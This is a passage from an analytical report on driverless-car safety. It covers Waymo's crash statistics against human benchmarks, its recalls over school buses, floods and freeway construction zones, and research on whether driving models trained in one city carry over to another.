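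| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

Waymo reports its biggest advantage over human drivers in San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues found a smaller advantage there than in the other two larger cities. The main reason is which human drivers they used for comparison. They included drivers in the whole San Francisco urban area, which covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. They argue that the wider area is still a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it, and that anyone can define it easily. But using it makes San Francisco look like the safest of the four places for human drivers, whereas Scanlon and colleagues found that San Francisco County had the highest crash rate of the three counties they studied.

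Estimates of the human injury-crash rate in "San Francisco" vary sixfold, mostly because they cover different areas and apply different corrections. Using police reports as filed, the rate is 1.27 per million miles for the whole urban area and 3.98 for the county alone. Correcting the county figure for unreported crashes raises it to 5.82, and increasing that by Chen and colleagues' 38% reweighting would give about 8.0. Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71, perhaps because its service now extends into other parts of the Bay Area. The figures also come from slightly different years.

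The two comparisons also count different crashes. Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged property, which states record unevenly. Arizona requires a police report when damage exceeds $300, and California when it exceeds $1,000. Some Californian agencies also send few or none of their reports of damage-only crashes to the state database. Human drivers in California may therefore look safer than they are, which would shrink Waymo's measured advantage there. For injury crashes alone, the advantage is similar in all three larger cities, at 75–81%, although these figures come from only 14 Waymo crashes.

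Austin's result is almost useless as a measure of transfer. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over the 555,000 miles Waymo drove there, and Waymo had two. Those numbers are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 87% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Even if the cars were as safe in Austin as in Phoenix, they would have had about a one-in-eight chance of two or more crashes. The data also end before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in March 2025. The hub covers 38 times as many miles in Austin, so it is much better evidence about that city.

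Teoh and colleagues' study strengthens the case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because it reaches a similar result with a different method and without relying on Waymo's benchmark. The study isn't wholly independent, since its mileage data come from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in Waymo's future locations or for other companies.

Their yearly figures give a rough test of whether the cars crash more when they are new to an area. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate fell from 2.44 crashes per million miles in 2023, when large-scale driverless driving there was just beginning, to 1.41 in 2024. But the rate also fell in Phoenix, where Waymo had been driving for years, from 1.53 to 0.96. Better software could explain both declines, and so could chance, since the two cities had only 16 such crashes between them in 2023. A better test would compare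 the first few million miles in each city under the same software release, but Waymo combines all releases in its published rates.

### What zero serious crashes can show

Waymo has had no crash with a serious or fatal injury in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles. How much this tells us depends on how likely a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be to have the same record. If such a fleet would average λ such crashes over some distance, and crashes happen independently, the chance that it has none is e^(−λ), the same formula as for test drives missing a rare local peculiarity.

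In Atlanta the human benchmark is 0.22 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of serious crashes over 8.624 million miles is λ = 1.9. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had no serious crashes with probability e^(−1.9), or about 15%.

| City | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark for serious crashes | Expected at the human rate | Chance of zero at the human rate |
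|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.624 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.064 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.098 | 0.15 | 10.1 | less than 0.01% |

The evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers is overwhelming in Los Angeles, fairly strong in Austin, and slight in Atlanta. Waymo's first published Atlanta figures covered 5.4 million miles through March 2026. According to CleanTechnica, Waymo pointed out that its cars had no serious crashes over that distance, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had a 30% chance of no serious crashes.

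Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to bring this chance down to 5%. It drove 3.2 million miles there between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would have reached 13.6 million around late November. The count of zero serious crashes could also rise without a new crash, because Waymo needs a police report to class an injury as serious and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

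It is harder to tell whether safety carried over than whether the cars beat human drivers. Across all five cities, Waymo has had three serious crashes, or about 0.011 per million miles. If the rate in Atlanta were ten times as high, there would still be about a 39% chance of seeing no serious crashes there. Atlanta's record is therefore what we would expect if safety had not deteriorated, but it can't rule out a severe deterioration. Using the other cities' records to help estimate Atlanta's rate requires assuming that Atlanta resembles them, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

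Rarer outcomes take far longer to judge. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a fleet would need for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the national human crash rate. A fleet whose true rate was a quarter of the human rate would need about 6 million miles for injury crashes, 93 million for serious injuries and 560 million for fatal crashes. A new city's record can therefore show fairly quickly whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it can't show on its own whether they kill fewer. Even Waymo's 271 million miles in all five cities are too few to show that.

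### Roads, cities and companies without a crash rate

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for statistical analysis. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues provide human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. These benchmarks will probably be harder to beat than those for surface streets, at least for fatal crashes. Across 50 American urban areas, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and a car that stops in a lane is in much greater danger.

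The hub also has no crash rates for any city that opened after Atlanta, because Waymo includes only cities with enough miles for statistical comparison. This is reasonable, but the public figures therefore lag behind the expansion. They also cover no place with much snow, so they are little help in judging winter driving in Denver. When rates for the newer cities appear, the percentages will again depend partly on how often local human drivers crash. According to Waymo, human drivers on surface streets have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston.

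Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for operators other than Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) tries to avoid the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types between robotaxis and human drivers. But the mix can't show whether the overall crash rate is high or low. In Teoh and colleagues' data, side-on "T-bone" collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise may have handled intersections worse, or it may have had fewer crashes of other kinds.

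The best current evidence on these companies is a list of incidents. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but Tesla redacts almost everything important in its reports, including the description of what happened. Over the same August-to-March period, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries or alleged injuries, some of them with a safety driver on board. Both fleets are much smaller than Waymo's, so we would expect low counts whether or not the cars are safe. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, which would make it the closest rival to Waymo in experience. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and according to Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, censors remove posts about driverless cars crashing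 or getting into trouble. In April 2026, a failure too large to hide stopped Apollo Go's cars all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

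## What failed when the cars met unfamiliar conditions

Waymo has issued five recalls since December 2025. In at least three of them, the cars detected the school bus, the flood water or the police officer and then responded wrongly. Many of the failures happened in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo has driven longest. So even in a city the company knows well, its cars can meet unfamiliar conditions, such as a type of road, a storm or a crowd.

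A robotaxi recall usually leaves the cars on the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it files a notice with NHTSA and then changes the software or restricts where the cars drive.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong | Did the cars detect the problem? | What Waymo changed | Did the change hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Yes | Software | Violations continued |
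| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into flood water on a 40 mph road | Yes | Limits on where and when cars drive | Unclear |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | No in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Software, closure information and remote help | No |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear | No freeway trips for now | Final remedy unfinished |
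| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car crashed after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Yes, at first | Software | Too early to tell |

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students who were getting off.

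Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The fleet had already encountered school buses when the August 2025 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, reached most of its cars in mid-September. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on to clear the path.

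If Waymo's account is right, the same release could have caused the same behaviour in Phoenix without anyone reporting it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on a bystander witnessing the incident.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district replied that five of its 19 recorded violations came after that, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that didn't yet have the fix, since the rollout took 12 days.

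The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. A fair comparison would need each group's number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

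In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, so a slow rollout can't explain them (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The review is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and outside Austin a violation may easily go unrecorded.

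The later violations may also have had other causes. In Austin on 12 January 2026, the car drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented that. According to the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop, and five human drivers also passed the bus. Two days later, the district reported another violation involving a bus on a special-needs route.

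Koopman argues that Waymo has a problem whether its cars' behaviour around school buses was old or new. If it was old, the company either missed it or failed to act until the public complained. If it was new, as Waymo stated in its filing, earlier miles didn't predict how the new software would behave around school buses. This is a strong objection to using lifetime mileage as evidence of whether the cars will follow a particular rule. It is a weaker objection to the average injury-crash rate, which combines 183 crashes over many software releases.

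### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo says the defect affects faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" for such water. Waymo doesn't explain why in the filing, but the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping in a fast lane.

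The recall covers cars produced since March 2022, so the weakness had probably been in the fleet for years before a storm exposed it. The failure rate in this situation (*r* in the earlier notation) was high, but the situation's share of all driving (*q*) was close to zero. Waymo had tested in Miami's rain, but driving in rain is a different task from judging whether a flooded road is passable.

The weather limits and map changes that Waymo introduced the same day keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding is more likely. This probably protects passengers well as long as the forecasts and maps are good. But a car that met deep water on a fast road might still not stop. In May, NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

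### Freeway construction zones

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after its cars had driven themselves on freeways for years. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The cars did not recognize the closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

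On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's filing gives two possible causes, and both may have applied. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or it may have prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. Better perception would help with the first problem but not the second.

The Star reports passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride through a construction zone in May. He said his car swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

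Waymo suspended freeway driving on 19 May and began updating the cars on 16 June. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Sataua says passenger rides gradually returned from late July.

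Despite these changes, Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers reports. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

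On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else, though it still tests its cars there with specialists at the wheel.

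The June fix was incomplete. Waymo's filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per freeway mile may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown, but the published figures don't include freeway mileage.

The entries were also clustered, with at least 18 of the 24 happening on just four days. Cones that confuse one human driver may not confuse the next, but every Waymo on the same software release has the same weakness, so one site can confuse many cars. The earlier calculations of what can be inferred from zero serious crashes assumed that crashes happen independently. If errors cluster, a long period without a serious crash is less reassuring, because the fleet may just not have encountered such a site yet.

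### Officers who direct traffic

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had evidently interpreted the directions correctly at first but had trouble continuing to follow them once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, too recently to judge the result.

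California's order also cited a Waymo that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so crews can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked it.

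The traffic break is a good test of generalization because many people have never seen one either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He had no rule for the situation and inferred the right response from what he knew about police, while the Waymo treated the patrol cars more like slow traffic.

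### A blackout and a crowd in San Francisco

Neither of San Francisco's two best-known robotaxi disruptions led to a recall. One was a power outage in December 2025 that left nearly 1,600 Waymos stopped for at least two minutes. Stopping suggests that the cars detected a problem, and it is usually safer than driving on, but a stopped car can still block a fire engine. A single dark traffic light is a routine fault, but a blackout darkens many at once, so any response that relies on remote staff has to work for much of the fleet at the same time.

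On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people filled the waterfront for fireworks. Waymo cars blocked intersections as the crowds tried to leave, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several cars ran out of battery in the gridlock, and tow trucks couldn't reach them. A Waymo spokesperson said the problems had several causes and acknowledged that the cars had added to the congestion.

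At least two cars also drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Rose Peterson, a passenger in the other, said a man ran into the road, put a firework down and lit it, and the car then drove over it. It is unclear whether the software missed the firework or detected it and misjudged the danger.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to set standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, and backed a federal bill that would require companies to staff a hotline for emergency responders. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote on 8 July that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. Delaying an ambulance doesn't raise an operator's crash rate, so a company with an excellent injury record may still be causing this kind of harm.

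### What made the situations unfamiliar

The cars most often had difficulty when an everyday rule stopped applying. Drivers should usually make way for a bus, but they must wait when a school bus has its stop arm out. A freeway lane is normally open, but a crew may close it with cones. An officer's hand signal overrides a green light, and a slow vehicle that drivers could normally pass may be a patrol car holding traffic back. These are changes in p(y|x), the right response to a situation that otherwise looks familiar. More driving in ordinary conditions would mostly have reinforced the everyday rule.

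The flood and the firework were closer to situations that the fleet had hardly encountered. The blackout and the crowd mostly combined familiar things, such as dark traffic lights, pedestrians in the road and slow traffic, in unusual amounts. They also exposed a limit of the formula for *R*, which adds up the failures of individual cars and so misses their combined effect. Fifty cars stalled on the same few streets can block traffic and keep tow trucks from getting through.

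Moving to a new city explains little of these failures. San Antonio was a new market, but the flood recall covered Waymo's whole fleet. Phoenix was the company's most familiar city, yet its cars still missed ramp closures there, because driving on surface streets had done little to prepare them for freeway roadworks. Anyone judging an expansion should therefore treat a new type of road, season or event as a new setting, even in a city where the cars have driven for years.

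Some serious incidents happen in familiar conditions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. Any driver should expect children to run into the road near a school. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so an important question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

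### Do the cars recognize an unfamiliar situation?

Koopman says that driverless technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. In his view, Waymo hasn't solved this problem and relies on remote humans instead. The recalls support him in part. At the Phoenix ramps, the cars missed the closure. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. That failure fits overconfidence better than poor perception, because the car had the information it needed to stop.

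The Austin car is a counterexample because it stopped, identified what was uncertain about the school bus and sent the right question. The cars that froze in the blackout also seem to have detected a problem. So the cars can sometimes detect that they need help, but this is useful only if the help is correct and comes in time. The Austin car received a wrong answer, and Slade got no answer until his ride through the construction zone was over.

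Published incidents can't show how often the cars recognize trouble, because nobody files a recall or posts a video when a car stops, asks for help and gets good advice. The public record therefore overstates the share of unfamiliar situations that end badly. Waymo could correct for this by publishing how often its cars ask for help, how often the answer is wrong, and how often staff later find that a car should have asked but didn't.

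Trujillo, Waymo's head of expansion, says the company's goal is for the cars to handle unusual situations "regardless if we've seen them before". A car that could do this wouldn't need to recognize new situations as often, because its normal response would usually be right. The repeated failures in construction zones show that Waymo hasn't reached this goal, at least on freeways.

### Are the failures becoming rarer?

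Waymo has issued five recalls since December 2025, including the two in November. The Star counted three in the 22 months before that, so the monthly rate has roughly tripled. This appears to conflict with Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp's claim that the rate of unusual incidents is falling as the company expands. Karp also says the recalls were proactive.

Adjusting for mileage removes most of the increase. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week, which implies roughly 140 million by the end of November. Waymo reported a total of 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the average pace of those seven months, the fleet would drive about 225 million miles in the year from December 2025.

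| Period | Recalls | Estimated miles (millions) | Miles per recall (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2025 | 3 | 140 | 47 |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | 5 | 225 | 45 |

Recalls per mile were therefore about the same in both periods. They may have fallen somewhat, because the 140 million miles include some driven before the 22 months began, and the growing fleet probably drove more than 225 million in the later period. But eight recalls are too few to rule out a large change, and the true rate could have fallen by four-fifths or risen more than sixfold.

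Recalls are also a crude measure of how often the cars fail. The flood recall followed one reported event and the June construction recall followed at least 13, but each counts as one recall. Two of the five recalls concern nearly the same problem, closed freeway lanes. Companies differ in how readily they file recalls, so a cautious company can have more than a careless one. To support Karp's claim, Waymo would need to define "unusual incident" and publish how many occur per million miles.

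Even if Karp is right, cities may see more of these failures. Waymo's fleet grew more than fivefold between early 2025 and August 2026. If each car drives as much as before, the rate of incidents per mile has to fall by more than 80% to keep the total from rising. Waymo can therefore truthfully report a lower rate while police and fire departments deal with more stranded cars every month.

Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher on driverless-car policy quoted in The Star, questions whether many of these cases are unusual. He says a marathon or festival that draws tens of thousands of people is a normal weekend in a big city. Morrison likewise says emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The industry uses that term for situations that nobody trained the cars to handle. School buses stop every school day, and the Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance.

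Raifman's argument is persuasive because it separates events that are rare per mile from events that are hard to foresee. The Fourth of July is a tiny share of a year's driving, but everyone knows when it is. A company can reasonably say it didn't expect a man to light a firework in front of a car, but it can't say that about crowds at an annual fireworks show. Foresight may not be enough, however. Waymo had sent an employee to San Francisco's emergency operations centre, limited where riders could hail its cars and arranged for a team to take manual control of stuck ones, yet reports of stalled Waymos began more than two hours before the show.

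## Testing driving models in cities they were not trained on

Researchers can measure zero-shot transfer directly by training a driving model in one city and running it in another without adjustment. The models usually do worse in the new city, sometimes much worse. But part of the drop often comes from a weak model or a harder city, and training on the new city's map can eliminate most of the rest.

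### Isolating the effect of a new city

The ideal test changes only the city. Researchers train a model in city A, test it in both A and B, and keep the network and the scoring the same. They also need a second model trained in B for comparison, because a low score by the first model in B may only mean that B is harder to drive in.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with Boston and Singapore shows why it matters to compare a driving policy moved to a new city with one trained there. Their Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios. That figure alone would exaggerate the effect of the move, because a policy trained to imitate Singapore drivers succeeded in only 55%, about 13 percentage points more. In Boston, the Singapore policy succeeded in 37% of scenarios and the Boston policy in 56%, a gap of 19 points.

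Datasets recorded in different cities also differ in format, map detail and labelling, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the city. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted several datasets to a common format and tested models that predict where vehicles will go next. The models still did significantly worse on datasets they hadn't trained on, although larger and more varied training data helped substantially.

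### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for the next few seconds of a recorded drive. Researchers compare this plan with what the human driver did, and count a collision if the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. The recording continues regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the model's choices move the car, so an early mistake changes the situations it faces later.

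Open-loop tests miss errors that accumulate. Suppose a model makes the car drift 20 centimetres to the right every second. An open-loop test returns the car to the human driver's path at each new frame, so a three-second plan is never more than 60 centimetres off. In a closed-loop test, the car would be two metres off after ten seconds and might have left the road. Open-loop tests can also exaggerate danger, because the other cars in the recording can't brake to avoid the planned path.

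Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran both open-loop and closed-loop tests in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. On clear images, six models had open-loop collision rates between 0.07% and 1.61%. Five other models, driving closed-loop in simulation, each collided on two to six of ten routes. These figures can't be converted into each other because the models and roads differed, and a route lasts much longer than the three-second plans in the open-loop test.

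Open-loop collision rates are useful for comparing models on the same recordings, but they don't measure how many times a car would crash per mile. A real car replaces each three-second plan long before it ends, and other drivers react to the car. An hour contains 1,200 three-second plans, so a collision rate of 0.5%, taken literally, would mean six crashes an hour.

Closed-loop results depend heavily on what the simulator contains. In *CORAL* (2026), a policy trained in one simulated town succeeded on at least 68% of short routes in each of seven unseen towns, but there was no other traffic. The three methods in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) were also trained in one simulated town, and they averaged only 6–14% success in four unseen ones. Success rate is also a poor measure of harm, because the method with the lowest success rate had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h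 for the other two.

### Adapting to Singapore from its map

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published NOMAD, the method that raised the Boston policy's success rate in Singapore to over 90%. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers, using 3,200 recorded nine-second scenarios from Boston, or about eight hours of driving. Every tenth of a second, the policy predicts the change in position and heading that a human driver would make.

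They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map. Their software placed cars at random along the lanes and gave each one a starting speed and a goal farther down the road. It produced 25,600 scenes, none of which included examples of how Singapore drivers act. Copies of the policy drove all the moving cars, an approach called self-play, and the policy learned by trial and error from the rewards and penalties described earlier. This training took 72 GPU-hours, a small amount of computing.

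A policy that learns only from such simple rewards may reach its goals by driving in ways no human would. NOMAD therefore penalizes departures from the original Boston policy:

objective = reward term − λ × D, where D = Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a)/π(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability the Boston policy gives to action *a*, π(a) is the probability the adapted policy gives it, and the sum runs over all possible actions. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the adapted policy becomes less likely to take actions that the original favoured.

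Suppose the Boston policy keeps right with probability 0.9 and keeps left with probability 0.1. If the adapted policy keeps to each side half the time, D is 0.37. If it reverses the original preference, D is 1.76. Training can still produce this reversal if keeping right leads to enough collisions, but it tends to preserve Boston habits that work in Singapore. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.08. Higher values made the driving more human-like, but fewer cars reached their goals.

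The table gives results from the Singapore test. The realism score measures how closely the policy's speeds, spacing and position on the road match those of recorded human drivers.

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD: Boston imitation, then practice on Singapore's map | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
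| Practice on Singapore's map without imitation | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the policy's action steps | 88% | 0.81 |

NOMAD's scores don't show that it drives better than people. The human drives score only 88% because converting them into the policy's action steps loses precision, so some cars miss the goal. A drive also counts as a success whenever the car arrives within nine seconds, and the simulator lets cars continue after a collision, so some successful drives may include one.

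### Which differences between cities matter

The Boston policy failed in Singapore mostly because of the shape of the roads. Out of all scenarios, it failed by leaving the road in 36%, running out of time in 20.5%, and colliding in 3.9%. Singapore's lanes are often narrower, and cars drifted out of them. After the policy practiced on the Singapore map, failures from leaving the road fell to 0.9%, from running out of time to 6.5%, and from collisions to 0.7%.

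The side of the road that traffic drives on had surprisingly little effect on performance. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenarios so that traffic kept right, as in Boston, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. NOMAD also gave similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right. The head-on collision described earlier, caused by a Singapore policy keeping left in Boston, is a real failure, but such errors account for little of the overall loss.

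Extra practice in Boston did not replace practice in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy self-play only on Boston scenarios, it improved somewhat in Singapore but levelled off far below NOMAD. A policy that also had 3,200 recorded Singapore drives did only modestly better than NOMAD. So, at least in this test, NOMAD got from the map most of what it could have learned from local human driving.

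This is encouraging for companies, because maps are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. But the test had no cameras and simplified the car's physics, so it couldn't show differences in how cities look or how cars handle. The realism score also doesn't directly measure horn use, signalling or courtesy gestures. Some gaps in the map caused failures too. The map didn't mark kerbside parking, so the practice scenes lacked realistic rows of parked cars, and the adapted policy sometimes drove too cautiously to pass parked cars in time.

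NOMAD also used slightly more local information than "no driving data" suggests. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density and speed limits from Singapore recordings, although they say a company could get these figures elsewhere. Moderate errors in density made almost no difference, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate. The practice and test scenes used the same road network in one Singapore district, so NOMAD was tested on new traffic in streets it had practised on. This is more like a company preparing for a mapped service area than a car arriving somewhere unknown.

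Another concern with self-play is that the cars might learn to cooperate only with copies of themselves. When the other cars followed recorded human paths instead, NOMAD's success rate fell, probably because those cars couldn't yield or respond. NOMAD still beat the unadapted policy by a wide margin.

### Models that drive from camera images

In November 2026, Fang and colleagues published a test of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. They trained it only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, then ran it open-loop on recordings from three Singapore districts. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

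| Place | Path error | Collision rate | Collision rate after adapting during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high in Singapore as in Boston, but a few more collisions in Boston would make these ratios much smaller, because a rate of 0.01% is only one plan in 10,000. The path error, which roughly doubled, is a steadier measure. Fang and colleagues didn't report results for a SparseDrive model trained in Singapore, so some of the increase may be because Singapore's streets are harder to drive. The fivefold difference between Queenstown and Holland Village suggests that the district matters a lot.

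Path error is also a poor guide to collisions. In the small share of Singapore scenes where road users interacted most, SparseDrive's path error was only 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, yet its collision rate was 1.15%. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) found a similar mismatch on recorded drives in Germany, where none of the models it tested had trained. Alpamayo, a 10-billion-parameter model with much broader training, stayed closest to the human path, but a planner less than a hundredth of its size, which scores possible paths, had the lowest collision rate, at 0.68%.

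Fang and colleagues adapted SparseDrive as it ran and recovered between 8% and 46% of its lost collision-avoidance performance. Their method adjusts about one in 11,000 of the network's parameters. It pushes the model towards more confident perception and compares the model's earlier prediction of the car's position with the actual position. It rejects any update that widens the gap between the two.

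In an open-loop test, however, a human drove the car, so its actual positions gave the model examples of how a person drives in Singapore. Without a human driver, the model would compare its predictions with movements it had produced itself, which may be wrong, so the gains in Singapore could be smaller.

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite move, from Singapore to Boston. It compared models trained only on Singapore with a control group trained on both cities, using the same Boston scenes for all of them. The final column gives results for models that also trained on CityGen's artificial images.

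| Result in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Singapore plus CityGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection score | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Road-layout score | 76.01 | 43.47 | 50.84 |
| Path error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Without Boston data, the object-detection score was 38% lower and the road-layout score 43% lower, while the collision rate was only 18% higher. Perception therefore transferred much worse than planning. This may be partly because the planner, UniAD, also receives data on the car's own motion, which helps predict where a human driver will be a few seconds later. The models trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, so these gaps may overstate the effect of changing city.

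CityGen makes images of Singapore's streets look like Boston's. It keeps lanes and vehicles in the same positions, so the original labels remain valid, and generates new images using descriptions of unlabelled Boston footage. Training on these images closed 46% of the gap in object detection, 35% in path error and 23% in road layout. When Qian and colleagues used descriptions of Singapore instead, the gains in detection and road layout were much smaller and path error got worse, so unfamiliarity with Boston's appearance was an important cause of the gap.

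The collision results are less convincing. The CityGen model had a lower collision rate than the one trained on both cities, and a version with half the labelled Singapore data had a lower rate still, at 0.333%. Removing data is unlikely to have made the planner safer, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

NOMAD and CityGen identify different obstacles because each could detect only certain ones. NOMAD works from maps, so a city's appearance couldn't affect its results. CityGen keeps Singapore's road geometry, so it can correct only for differences in appearance. A car that relies on cameras has to cope with differences in both road geometry and appearance.

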